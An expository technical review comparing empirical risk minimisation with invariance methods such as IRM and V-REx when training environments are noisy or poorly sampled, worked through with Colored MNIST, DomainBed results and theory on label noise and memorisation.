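# Learning invariant predictors when some training environments are noisy or poorly sampled: how robust methods compare with empirical risk minimisation

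## Training environments and the ways in which one can be unreliable

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labelled examples to predict a label from an input. The standard theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, but often they don't. When a hospital replaces its scanner, or a wildlife camera moves from a forest to a lakeshore, a model that did well on the old data can do badly on the new. The field of out-of-distribution generalisation studies how to train models that still predict well after such changes. Many of its methods use data from several sources and aim to use only the patterns that hold in all of them.

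Sources differ in quality as well as content. One hospital's records may contain more wrong diagnoses than another's, its machine may produce grainier images, or it may have sent only forty cases. A method that compares sources can confuse poor data with a real difference between them. The more elaborate methods have little advantage to lose because, as Qiao and Low (2024) note in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, none of them clearly beats plain training on pooled data across the standard benchmarks.

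### Environments, groups and risk

An environment, also called a domain, is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, for example as squared error, or as 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The risk R_e(f) of a predictor f in environment e is the average loss f would have on unlimited data from e.

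Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss over all the training data. If one environment supplies 10,000 examples and another 100, pooling them gives the second about 1% of the influence. Qiao and Low also define an environment-balanced ERM, which adds up the environments' average losses and so gives the small environment half the influence. The choice between pooling and balancing matters a good deal when the small environment is also the noisy one.

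Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the usual goal as a low out-of-distribution (OOD) risk:

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all environments e in E_all

E_all contains every environment in which someone might use the model, including unrecorded ones, and the training environments are a small part of it. Computing the maximum over E_all from training data requires an assumption about how the unseen environments relate to the seen ones, so experiments instead report OOD accuracy, which is the accuracy on a held-out environment whose distribution differs from those of the training environments.

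In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) keeps the maximum risk over environments as the simplest definition of OOD risk that captures the problem, but points out that environments harder or more random than others will dominate the maximum. Two predictors that tie in the hardest environment get the same OOD risk, even if one is much worse in an easy environment.

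A group is a subpopulation, often defined by the label and some other feature. In a collection of animal photographs, the groups might be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two environments can contain the same four groups in different proportions. If the new environment can be any mixture of the groups, the OOD risk is the highest risk in any group, because a weighted average of the group risks cannot exceed the largest of them. Many experiments therefore measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

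A stock example in this literature is telling cows from camels in photographs. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's. Grass predicts "cow" well in both countries, but it fails on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same. An invariant predictor uses only invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues define it through a representation, which is a function of the input. The representation yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), this means that the average label, given the represented features, must be the same in every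 environment.

Their small regression example illustrates the condition. A cause X1 has variance v, and the outcome Y is X1 plus noise, also of variance v. X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1, so it is an effect of the outcome. In the first training environment v is 10, and in the second it is 20. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a slope of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X1 and X2 together gives coefficients of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The joint regression fits both environments far better, but it puts nearly all its weight on X2, which doesn't help predict Y in any environment where something other than Y sets X2.

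The slope on X1 is the same in both environments, but the variance of the remaining error is 10 in one and 20 in the other. An invariant predictor can therefore have different losses across environments, and usually will when noise levels differ.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them together, so the separate environments were lost. Arjovsky and colleagues created new environments by adding colour to the images, and the result, Colored MNIST, became the field's basic test.

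1. Assign a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Choose a colour from the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

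Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. Because the training environments are the same size, a rule that uses only colour scores 85% in training, but it scores 10% at test. A rule that uses only the digit can at best recover the preliminary label, which matches the final label 75% of the time, so it scores at most 75% in both training and test.

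A model that uses both the colour and the digit is no more accurate in training than one that uses the colour alone. In the pooled training data, the odds that the colour indicates the correct label are 85 to 15, or nearly 6 to 1, while the odds for the digit are 3 to 1. When the two disagree, the best guess is therefore always the label indicated by the colour. The digit can still make the model's predicted probabilities more accurate.

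The accuracies of trained networks are close to these calculated values. In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The training figure is slightly above 85%, the most that any general rule can reach, which suggests that the network had also memorised some individual images. A network given only greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

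The order of the steps matters because the colour follows the final label, after the flip, and so carries information about which labels were flipped. If the colour followed the preliminary label instead, it would agree with the final label in only 65% and 70% of cases in the two training environments. The digit would then be the better feature in training as well, and ERM would not favour colour. The design misleads ERM only if label noise makes the invariant feature less predictive than the spurious one, without changing how often the spurious feature agrees with the recorded label.

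### Four defects

Label noise means wrong training labels. Experimenters usually simulate it with random flips, as in step 2 above. Qiao and Low defend large flip rates, which have been called unrealistic, by pointing out that missing information has much the same effect. If an X-ray does not show what the biopsy found, the biopsy result is partly random for any model given only the X-ray.

Random flips have a convenient property when there are two classes. If a rule has true error E and each label flips with probability η, then the rule's measured error is E + η(1 − 2E), a formula that Crammer, Kearns and Wortman use in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, a paper from 2005. With 25% flips, a perfect rule shows an error of 25% and a rule with a true error of 10% shows 30%. The ranking survives, but the gap has halved, and it takes roughly four times as many examples to see it. (The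 formula assumes that the flips are independent of everything the rule can read. Colour in Colored MNIST breaks that assumption.)

Feature noise is random corruption of the inputs, such as Gaussian noise added to an image. Unlike symmetric label noise, it changes which rule is best. In the earlier regression example, suppose a poor instrument in the first environment adds noise of variance 10 to its readings of X1. The true X1 also has variance 10 there, so the best slope on the recorded X1 falls from 1 to 0.5, while in the second environment it is still 1. The recorded X1 therefore fails the test for an invariant feature, although the true X1 still produces Y in the same way.

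An environment can also be unreliable because it has too few examples, even if its labels are correct and its inputs are clean. Whatever a method estimates from the small sample (a slope, an average loss, a gradient) will be off by chance. More data of the same kind shrinks this error toward zero.

The last defect, thin coverage, can occur in an environment of any size. *Regularization Penalty Optimization for Addressing Data Quality Variance in OoD Algorithms* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) counts both noisy data and data from sparsely sampled regions of the input range as low-quality, and it tracks data density separately from an environment's sample size. An environment with 10,000 cow photographs may include only a handful taken at night. The total does not show this shortage, and collecting more photographs in the same way fills the gap slowly.

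Even without noise, a model can learn a spurious rule if the training set has too few examples that break it. Arjovsky observes that a cow's shape predicts its label perfectly, while grass predicts it only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM would learn the shape if it had unlimited data. It relies on the grass instead because the training set has few cows off grass, and a large network can memorise those few. More data would not help in Colored MNIST, because the label flips limit the digit's accuracy to 75% however many images there are.

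### The noise floor and regret

The noise floor of an environment is the loss that even the best available predictor has there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract it from a predictor's risk to obtain the regret, also called excess risk:

Regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − (the lowest R_e of any available predictor)

Suppose the task is to guess a number that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, under squared error. The best guess is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25. A guess of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.26. This is much higher than a loss of 0.04 in some less noisy environment, but a better guess could reduce it by only 0.01.

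Label noise and feature noise raise the lowest loss any model can achieve in an environment. Too few examples, or poor coverage of the environment, does not change that minimum but tends to raise the trained model's regret, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum. Either problem can produce a high loss, so the loss alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The word "available" matters in this definition. If the only permitted guesses in the example were 0.3 and 0.6, the floor would be 0.26. The same happens in Colored MNIST, where the floor depends on whether the predictors may use colour. If they may, the figures are these, in percentage points of error:

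| Environment | Colour rule, error | Digit rule, error | Noise floor | Colour rule, regret | Digit rule, regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Second training | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Test | 90 | 25 | 10 | 80 | 15 |

The floor at test is 10 because a predictor made for that environment would reverse the colour rule. The digit rule has a much smaller worst-case regret than the colour rule over all three environments, but the colour rule has both lower regret and lower raw loss over the two training environments. If the images were grey, the floor would be 25 in every environment and the digit rule would have no regret.

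### What a noisy source is worth

Statisticians long ago faced a simpler version of the quality problem when combining measurements of one quantity from instruments of unequal precision. *Jackknife variance estimation for general two-sample statistics and applications to common mean* (Steland and Chang, 2017) gives the example of inspectors checking the octane level of petrol, who take many readings at the pump with cheap handheld devices and send a few samples to a laboratory.

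If two sources each provide 100 measurements, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the average of the first source alone has variance 1/100 = 0.010. Averaging all 200 measurements equally gives a variance of (100 × 1 + 100 × 9)/200² = 0.025, which is two and a half times as large. When the variances are known, the best choice is to weight each source by the inverse of its variance. The ratio is then 9 to 1, so the two averages get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance is 0.81 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 0.090 = 0.009. This is slightly lower than the variance from the clean source alone, and the 100 noisy measurements improve the estimate as much as about 11 more clean ones would.

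The weights need not be exact, since any weight between 0 and 0.2 on the noisy source is better than discarding it. Overestimating the noise is safer than underestimating it. Someone who believed the noisy source's standard deviation to be 2 would give it a weight of 0.2 and do only as well as if they had discarded it, while someone who believed it to be 6 would still do slightly better. Pooling two equally large sources with equal weight improves on using the cleaner one alone only if the noisier standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the other.

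The same trade-off appears with classifiers. Crammer and colleagues simulated twelve batches of labelled data, with between 0.1% and 50% of the labels flipped. The cleanest batch had 20 examples and the noisiest had 5,000. They trained on the cleanest batch, then on the cleanest two, and so on, weighting all examples equally. Error on clean test data was lowest, at 1.8%, with the first eight batches, whose flip rates went up to 10%. Using fewer batches left out useful data, and adding the next batch, which had 1,500 examples and a 20% flip rate, increased the error.

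Inverse-variance weighting requires known noise levels, but these can be estimated when all the measurements from a source share one. The Graybill–Deal estimator weights each source's average by the inverse of its estimated variance. *Alternative Estimation of the Common Mean of Two Normal Populations* gives the classical result that the combined estimate is more accurate than either average alone when each sample has at least 11 observations. The problem is much harder without source labels. In *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*, Compton and Valiant (2023) studied measurements that each have their own unknown variance, as in data gathered from many workers or websites. Their algorithm can estimate the mean of n measurements if roughly the fourth root of n have low noise, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier methods needed roughly the square root.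 For 10,000 measurements, the fourth root is 10 and the square root is 100. Recording which source each example came from is therefore useful even when invariance is not the goal.

The calculation also assumes that all the sources are centred on the same true value. If the noisy instrument has a weight of 0.1 and consistently reads too high, an offset of 0.32 is enough to cancel the whole gain from including it. The average of that source has a standard error of 0.3, so an offset of this size would be hard to notice in the data.

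Environments in the OOD problem are designed to share only some of the relationships between features and label, so weighting them by inverse variance can favour a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, a model that predicts from colour alone makes twice as many errors in the first training environment as in the second. Treating those errors as noise and weighting the environments by the inverse variance of the errors would give the first a weight of 0.36 and the second 0.64. This would make the spurious rule look more accurate, because colour would agree with the label in 86.4% of the weighted training data, up from 85%.

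## The case for pooling all the data: empirical risk minimisation

ERM estimates only one quantity, the average loss over all the training examples. Methods that compare environments need a separate estimate for each one, and a small environment gives a poor estimate. Suppose one environment has 100 examples and another has 10,000, with losses equally spread out in each. The standard error of the average loss is then ten times larger in the smaller environment. ERM averages over all 10,100 examples together, so the smaller environment adds a little information to a single estimate.

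ERM also has less to tune. Many competing methods add a penalty to the average loss, with a weight the user must choose. One is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) drew IRM's penalty weight at random from between 0.1 and 100,000, because nobody knows the right value in advance. A badly chosen penalty can do harm. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the loss and a penalty together can leave the loss higher than necessary, which lowers accuracy in both training and new environments.

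### When random errors average out

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives the most favourable result for ignoring noise. With two classes, the paper takes the distance between a label's probability and one half in the noisy data, and divides it by the same distance in clean data. Suppose an input has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in clean data, and a quarter of all labels flip at random. The noisy probability is 0.7, so the ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The paper sets the ratio to zero if the noise is lopsided enough to change which label is more likely.

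Let the ratio exceed κ for all but a share ε of inputs. ERM trained on the noisy labels, as if they were correct, then has an expected excess error on clean labels of at most about

ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n)

where n is the number of examples and V measures how rich the set of available predictors is. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, but ε doesn't. Zhu and Gangrade's group also prove that no method given only the noisy data can do much better in the worst case.

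Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random in one environment and 40% in another. The ratios are then 0.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the best label for each input is the same in the two environments, and ERM can find it without knowing which environment is noisier. But at a ratio of 0.2, ERM needs 25 times as many examples for the second term to reach the size it would have with clean labels.

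The theorem assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so it covers wrong labels but not a shift between environments. It also applies only to the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that squared error tolerates only uniform label noise, and that the other losses they studied don't tolerate label noise at all by their definition. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy, so the guarantee doesn't transfer directly. Noise in the inputs is a worse problem, because it flattens the estimated slope and more data doesn't correct this.

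### Pooled and balanced versions

Papers use the name ERM both for pooling all the examples and for a balanced version that gives each environment equal total weight. If one environment has 10,000 examples and another has 100, balancing gives a wrong label in the small one 100 times as much weight as a wrong label in the large one.

Much of the published evidence for pooling comes from the balanced version, which gives each environment equal weight. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call their baseline "pooling ERM", but their formula averages the loss within each environment and then across environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison software draws one batch from each environment at every training step. Their results apply to literal pooling only if the environments are similar in size.

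### How much data each method needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked how many examples ERM and IRM need under different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift the inputs change between environments, but the average label for a given input stays the same. ERM and IRM then converge on the same predictor. Suppose a method has to choose among H candidate predictors with losses of at most L, and should come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability 1 − δ. For ERM, this many examples are enough:

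(8L²/ν²) · ln(2H/δ)

For IRM, if H is large, the only change is that the 2 becomes a 4. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, that means about 4% more data. (Both are amounts that suffice, so the comparison can't settle which method learns faster in a particular case.)

However, ERM can be biased when an input is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. X2 is such an input in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues. When ERM pools equal numbers of examples from the two environments, its coefficients converge to about 0.06 for X1 and 0.94 for X2, whereas those of the invariant predictor are 1 and 0. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that ERM keeps this kind of bias even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the invariant predictor with a finite amount.

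Their guarantee for IRM requires linear or polynomial relationships and a number of environments that grows with the number of inputs. It also assumes that the outcome noise has the same variance in every environment. The regression example breaks that assumption, as would any set of sources in which one has noisier outcomes than the rest.

Experiments to test the theory used four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one version, the labels are correct, and colour predicts them only because of how the images were selected. ERM and IRM had similar test errors on this version. In the other three, 25% of the labels are flipped, and colour depends on the final label, on the flips, or on a mixture of the two. ERM did badly on all three at every sample size, and IRM did better. But when colour depended on the flips, IRM was only slightly better than guessing, with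 an error of 45% compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for ERM.

### DomainBed

The best-known evidence for ERM comes from DomainBed, a testbed first described in July 2020. Earlier methods had tended to be tested with their own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare fourteen methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions, fine-tuning a pretrained 50-layer network on most of the datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and held-out environment, and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in all.

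Besides ERM and IRM, the methods included variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) and CORAL. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, Group DRO gives more weight to environments with high loss, and CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent from the 2021 version. The third column of figures is calculated from the published averages for the other six datasets.

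| Method | All seven datasets | DomainNet | Other six datasets | Colored MNIST, colour reversed at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 66.6 | 40.9 | 70.9 | 10.0 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 41.5 | 71.8 | 9.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 33.6 | 71.0 | 10.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 33.9 | 70.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 33.3 | 70.1 | 10.0 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, and none of the gains was statistically significant. By comparison, moving from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network improved ERM by 3.7 points.

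The other methods' lower scores are weaker evidence for ERM. V-REx and IRM fall behind it almost entirely because of DomainNet, a dataset of about 590,000 images in 345 classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a near-tie is also partly to be expected, because most of the other methods behave like ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero.

The choice of datasets also makes a tie more likely. In the 2020 preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects how images map to labels. The others are close to covariate shift, where the theory of Ahuja and Wang's group gives neither method a clear advantage. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed at test, all fourteen methods scored about 10%. Their settings were chosen on held-back data from the training environments, where colour predicts the label. DomainBed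 is good evidence that ERM is hard to beat on ordinary image collections, but it provides little evidence about datasets with strong spurious features.

### When one rule suits every environment

It was unclear at the time why ERM did so well. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that a classical theory of domain adaptation did not tightly explain its accuracy. Zhu, Deng and colleagues offer an answer in their 2025 paper. They treat environments as random draws and judge a predictor by its average error in a new environment, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues use the worst case. They ask how much a predictor could gain from metadata about the environment, such as the age of the person who labelled a sentence.

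If a single rule picks the most probable label in every environment, a robust method cannot improve on the best error achievable by pooling, and ERM is hard to beat. The standard image benchmarks arguably meet this condition, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. The label probabilities can still differ between environments. Environments with 10% and 40% random label flips meet the condition, so unequal label noise of this kind is not by itself a reason to give up pooling.

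Posterior drift is the opposite case, in which the best label for the same input changes with the environment. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- Given the input and the metadata, the most probable label always leads the next one by at least γ in probability.
- Two random draws of metadata for the same input call for different labels with probability at least ε.

Ignoring the metadata then raises the lowest achievable error by at least γε/2. Suppose half the annotators call each remark in a set offensive with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. A predictor given the annotator's type errs 10% of the time, and one without it errs 50%. Here γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 20 percentage points. The actual gap is 40.

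In their test on sentences with disputed sentiment labels, ERM scored 49.1%, and adding a profile of the annotator, with facts such as age and region of upbringing, raised this to 90.5%. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, because they also don't use information about the annotator at test time. ERM's failure under posterior drift is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer those methods. The gain from metadata was much smaller on product reviews, from 72.2% to 73.4%. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, there was no gain with the largest CLIP network, an image model trained on captions.

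Nobody can check the single-rule condition using the training environments alone. In Colored MNIST, predicting from colour is the best rule in both training environments and fails only in the test environment.

Average error also hides uneven performance. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) imagine one rule that errs 30% of the time in every environment and another that never errs in half of the environments but errs 50% of the time in the rest. ERM picks the second, which has an average error of 25%, and they count this as a failure because that rule's worst case is poor. But if these are the only two rules available, ERM made the better choice in terms of worst-case regret, which is 30 points for the first rule and 20 for the second.

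### Are the right features already there?

A further argument for ERM is that networks trained with it already compute the features a robust predictor needs, and go wrong only in how they weight them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, fine-tuned a pretrained network with ERM, froze its features, and refitted only the last linear layer with labelled examples that included some from the test environment. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best methods of the time, and usually close to that of a network trained throughout with test-environment data. Refitting one linear layer could not have recovered useful features that ERM had discarded.

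This doesn't show how to find the right weights without labels from the new environment. The last layer may not be the best one to use either, since *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from earlier layers often transfer better. In the 2022 experiments, the same refit did poorly on a network that had been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned with ERM.

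With stronger pretraining, fine-tuning by ERM can reduce accuracy. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP model on five of the DomainBed datasets. It averaged 71.5% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after fine-tuning with ERM. CORAL, which matches features across environments, still brought no gain over ERM, at 65.0%. ERM was hard to beat in 2021, but methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state did much better here, with a best score of 78.1%.

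Even good pretrained features work poorly on some images. On images that the pretrained model matched only weakly to their correct labels, ERM scored 47.0% and the best combination of methods 57.2%, against 75.8% for a model trained on data from all the environments. Teterwak and colleagues left out the images with the weakest matches because many were mislabelled. This removed 12.4% of one dataset and 7.6% of DomainNet, so the DomainBed comparison had included a fair amount of label noise.

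### What the defenders concede

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that using ERM means assuming that training and test examples follow the same distribution, which nobody can test beforehand. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) argues that ERM can fall short even if the new environment is a mixture of the training environments, because it learns shortcuts specific to them. In that case, however, the predictor's risk is no higher than in the worst training environment, where the colour rule in Colored MNIST has an error of 20%.

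ERM's serious failures occur when the test environment falls outside the mix of training environments and a spurious feature that was strong in all of them weakens or reverses, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Label noise can worsen this, since Qiao and Low prove that it pushes ERM further towards spurious features. Colour agrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other, which is evidence that it is unreliable, but ERM averages the two and does not use the difference.

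## The case for penalties that enforce invariance

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is more accurate in one training environment than in the other, while the digit rule is equally accurate in both. Invariance penalties use this difference by adding a term to the loss that grows when a predictor behaves differently in different environments, so training gives up some accuracy for consistency.

### Invariant risk minimisation and IRMv1

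Arjovsky and colleagues write a predictor as a classifier w on top of a representation Φ. IRM is then the problem

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e

The problem has two levels because each candidate representation requires a second optimisation in every environment to find the best classifier for its features. Repeating these optimisations after every change to a neural network would take far too long, so the 2019 paper replaces the constraint with a penalty.

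Gradient descent can't minimise the obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, because that distance can jump from zero to a large value when the representation barely changes. In the regression example, suppose the representation leaves X1 unchanged and multiplies X2 by c, while w uses only X1. At c = 0 the penalty is correctly zero. At c = 0.001, each environment's best classifier compensates for the small scale by giving the second feature a weight in the hundreds, which makes the penalty large.

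The slope of the loss works better. If w is the best classifier in an environment, no small change to w lowers the loss there, so the gradient with respect to w is zero. One loophole remains, since shrinking the features and enlarging w to match leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient. Fixing w at the number 1 closes it, and the network's output becomes the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

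minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The derivative measures how the loss in an environment would change if all the network's outputs grew slightly. In a classifier, larger outputs mean more confident predictions. The penalty is therefore positive if the network is, on balance, overconfident or underconfident in any environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

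A network that outputs zero for every input also has zero penalty, and only the loss term rules it out. *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, a 2026 theoretical paper, analyses a two-layer linear model in which the lowest-order term of the loss is quadratic in the weights, while that of the IRMv1 penalty is fourth order. If training starts with small enough weights, the penalty therefore has almost no influence on which features the network learns first.

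### Equalising the losses: V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in loss directly. With m training environments, V-REx is

minimise Σ R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Training can reduce the variance by raising the loss in the easiest environment. This can be justified because a fixed predictor's expected loss is linear in the data distribution. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. The test distribution is therefore eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. The same weights give the colour rule a test error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, while the digit rule's error stays at 25%. A predictor with equal losses in the two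 training environments has the same loss everywhere on the line through them, including in the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal losses across environments can identify the causes of the outcome. In a linear model, a predictor with equal losses must use the true causal weights if the environments include three distinct interventions on every input. Wrong weights would have to satisfy a quadratic equation at all three intervention values, and a quadratic has at most two solutions. The theorem assumes that the data include all the causes and that the outcome is equally noisy in every environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does badly when the noise differs between environments.

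Both penalties can be calculated for two simple rules on Colored MNIST. The colour rule assigns 85% probability to the label the colour indicates, and the digit rule assigns 75% to the label the digit indicates. The losses below are cross-entropy, and the IRMv1 penalty is the sum over both environments.

| Rule | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
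| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| Digit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The colour rule is overconfident in the first environment, where colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second. Its total loss is still 0.28 lower than the digit rule's. With the penalty added, the digit rule has the lower loss only if the penalty weight is above about 19 in IRMv1 (λ) or about 37 in V-REx (β). Qiao and Low report that, in practice, the better models usually need weights above 100.

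With penalty weights that large, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test in the 2019 experiments, and V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7% in 2020. ERM reached only 17.1% at test. Krueger's group marks some of the results in their comparison as tuned on the test set, which is important because both methods failed in DomainBed without such tuning. The penalties can make a network rely on the digit, but we cannot tell from accuracy in the training environments which penalty weight will do so.

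IRM and V-REx also differ when the mix of inputs changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST in which the environments also had different proportions of classes, digits or shades. They tried 340 random settings of each method at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, no setting of IRM beat guessing. V-REx did so in only 23.7% of trials on the digit variant, and in 4.4% and 2.0% on the other two.

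### Why label noise favours the spurious rule

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. When data are finite and the model is large enough to memorise them, label noise is another argument for invariance penalties. Qiao and Low show that ERM can then fit noisy labels by combining a spurious rule with memorised exceptions.

The theory describes a linear classifier with three kinds of input. A few invariant features fully determine the clean label. A few spurious features agree with the clean label with probability γ. Thousands of nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label. Their pattern differs in every example, so the classifier can memorise an example by giving weight to its pattern. Noise then flips each label with probability η.

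Two classifiers can fit such a training set perfectly. One uses the invariant features and memorises the exceptions, and the other does the same with the spurious features. Both have almost no training loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Gradient descent tends towards whichever has the smaller norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

The comparison therefore depends on how many exceptions each rule leaves. With n examples, the invariant rule fails on the nη flipped labels. The spurious rule fails on n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η) examples, which is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more. Each memorised example adds about the same amount, C, to the squared norm, because random patterns in thousands of dimensions hardly overlap. Theorem 4.2 states that the spurious classifier has the smaller norm, with high probability, if

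‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side is the extra weight that the invariant rule needs, leaving memorisation aside. Qiao and Low assume that it is not negative, since an animal's shape is usually harder to learn than a green background. The right side is the cost of the spurious rule's additional exceptions. For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the numbers of exceptions are these:

| Label noise η | Exceptions to the invariant rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Difference |
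| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The factor 1 − γ is the share of clean examples that break the spurious rule. As γ approaches 1, this share approaches 0, so completing the spurious rule requires almost nothing extra.

Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the invariant rule's advantage over the spurious rule by 1 − 2η. In clean data, 10 of the 1,000 examples break the spurious rule and none break the invariant rule. If a quarter of the labels flip, about 2.5 of those 10 stop being evidence against the spurious rule and become exceptions to the invariant rule, so the advantage falls from 10 examples to 5 (7.5 minus 2.5). Flipped labels among the other 990 examples break both rules, so they don't change the difference.

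More data has the opposite effect. A rule itself needs roughly the same weight however many examples there are, while each new batch adds exceptions to memorise. The right side therefore grows in proportion to n, and eventually the condition fails. By this formula, 25% noise doubles the amount of data needed, and 40% noise multiplies it by five.

Simulations by Qiao and Low agree with the formula. They used 1,000 examples, five invariant features, five spurious ones with γ = 0.99, and 3,000 nuisance features. Without noise, ERM classified even the rare groups almost perfectly. As noise increased, error rose much faster in the rare groups than in the common ones, and adding data reduced the rare groups' error.

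The theorem compares two pure strategies, but a trained classifier can mix them. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture has an even smaller norm, so ERM learns neither pure rule. In the standard Colored MNIST, colour follows the flipped label, so noise helps the spurious feature more than it does in the theorem. Colour leaves fewer exceptions than the digit, so ERM would rely on it more even if it were no easier to learn.

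### How the penalties hinder memorisation

Memorising an exception means raising the predicted probability of a label that the general rule contradicts. IRMv1 can block this. Let φ be the network's raw output for one example with label y, and let σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) be the probability it assigns to label 1. Qiao and Low show that the gradient of IRMv1 for this example is ERM's gradient multiplied by

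α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y]

If the label is 1, ERM always increases φ, and the coefficient simplifies to 1 − 2λφ(1 − σ)(1 − φσ). This equals 1 when φ is zero and turns negative as φ grows, if λ is above about 4. With λ = 100, it is negative for predicted probabilities from just over 50% to about 78%. At 62% it is about −25, so a training step moves the prediction back towards 50% about 25 times as strongly as ERM would have moved it away.

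Above 78% the coefficient is positive again, so the penalty is a barrier that predictions can cross rather than an upper limit. Qiao and Low conjecture that only patterns that hold for most of the data can carry predictions past this barrier. Their derivation is simplified because it treats one example at a time. The actual penalty squares the average derivative over an environment, where overconfident and underconfident examples can offset each other.

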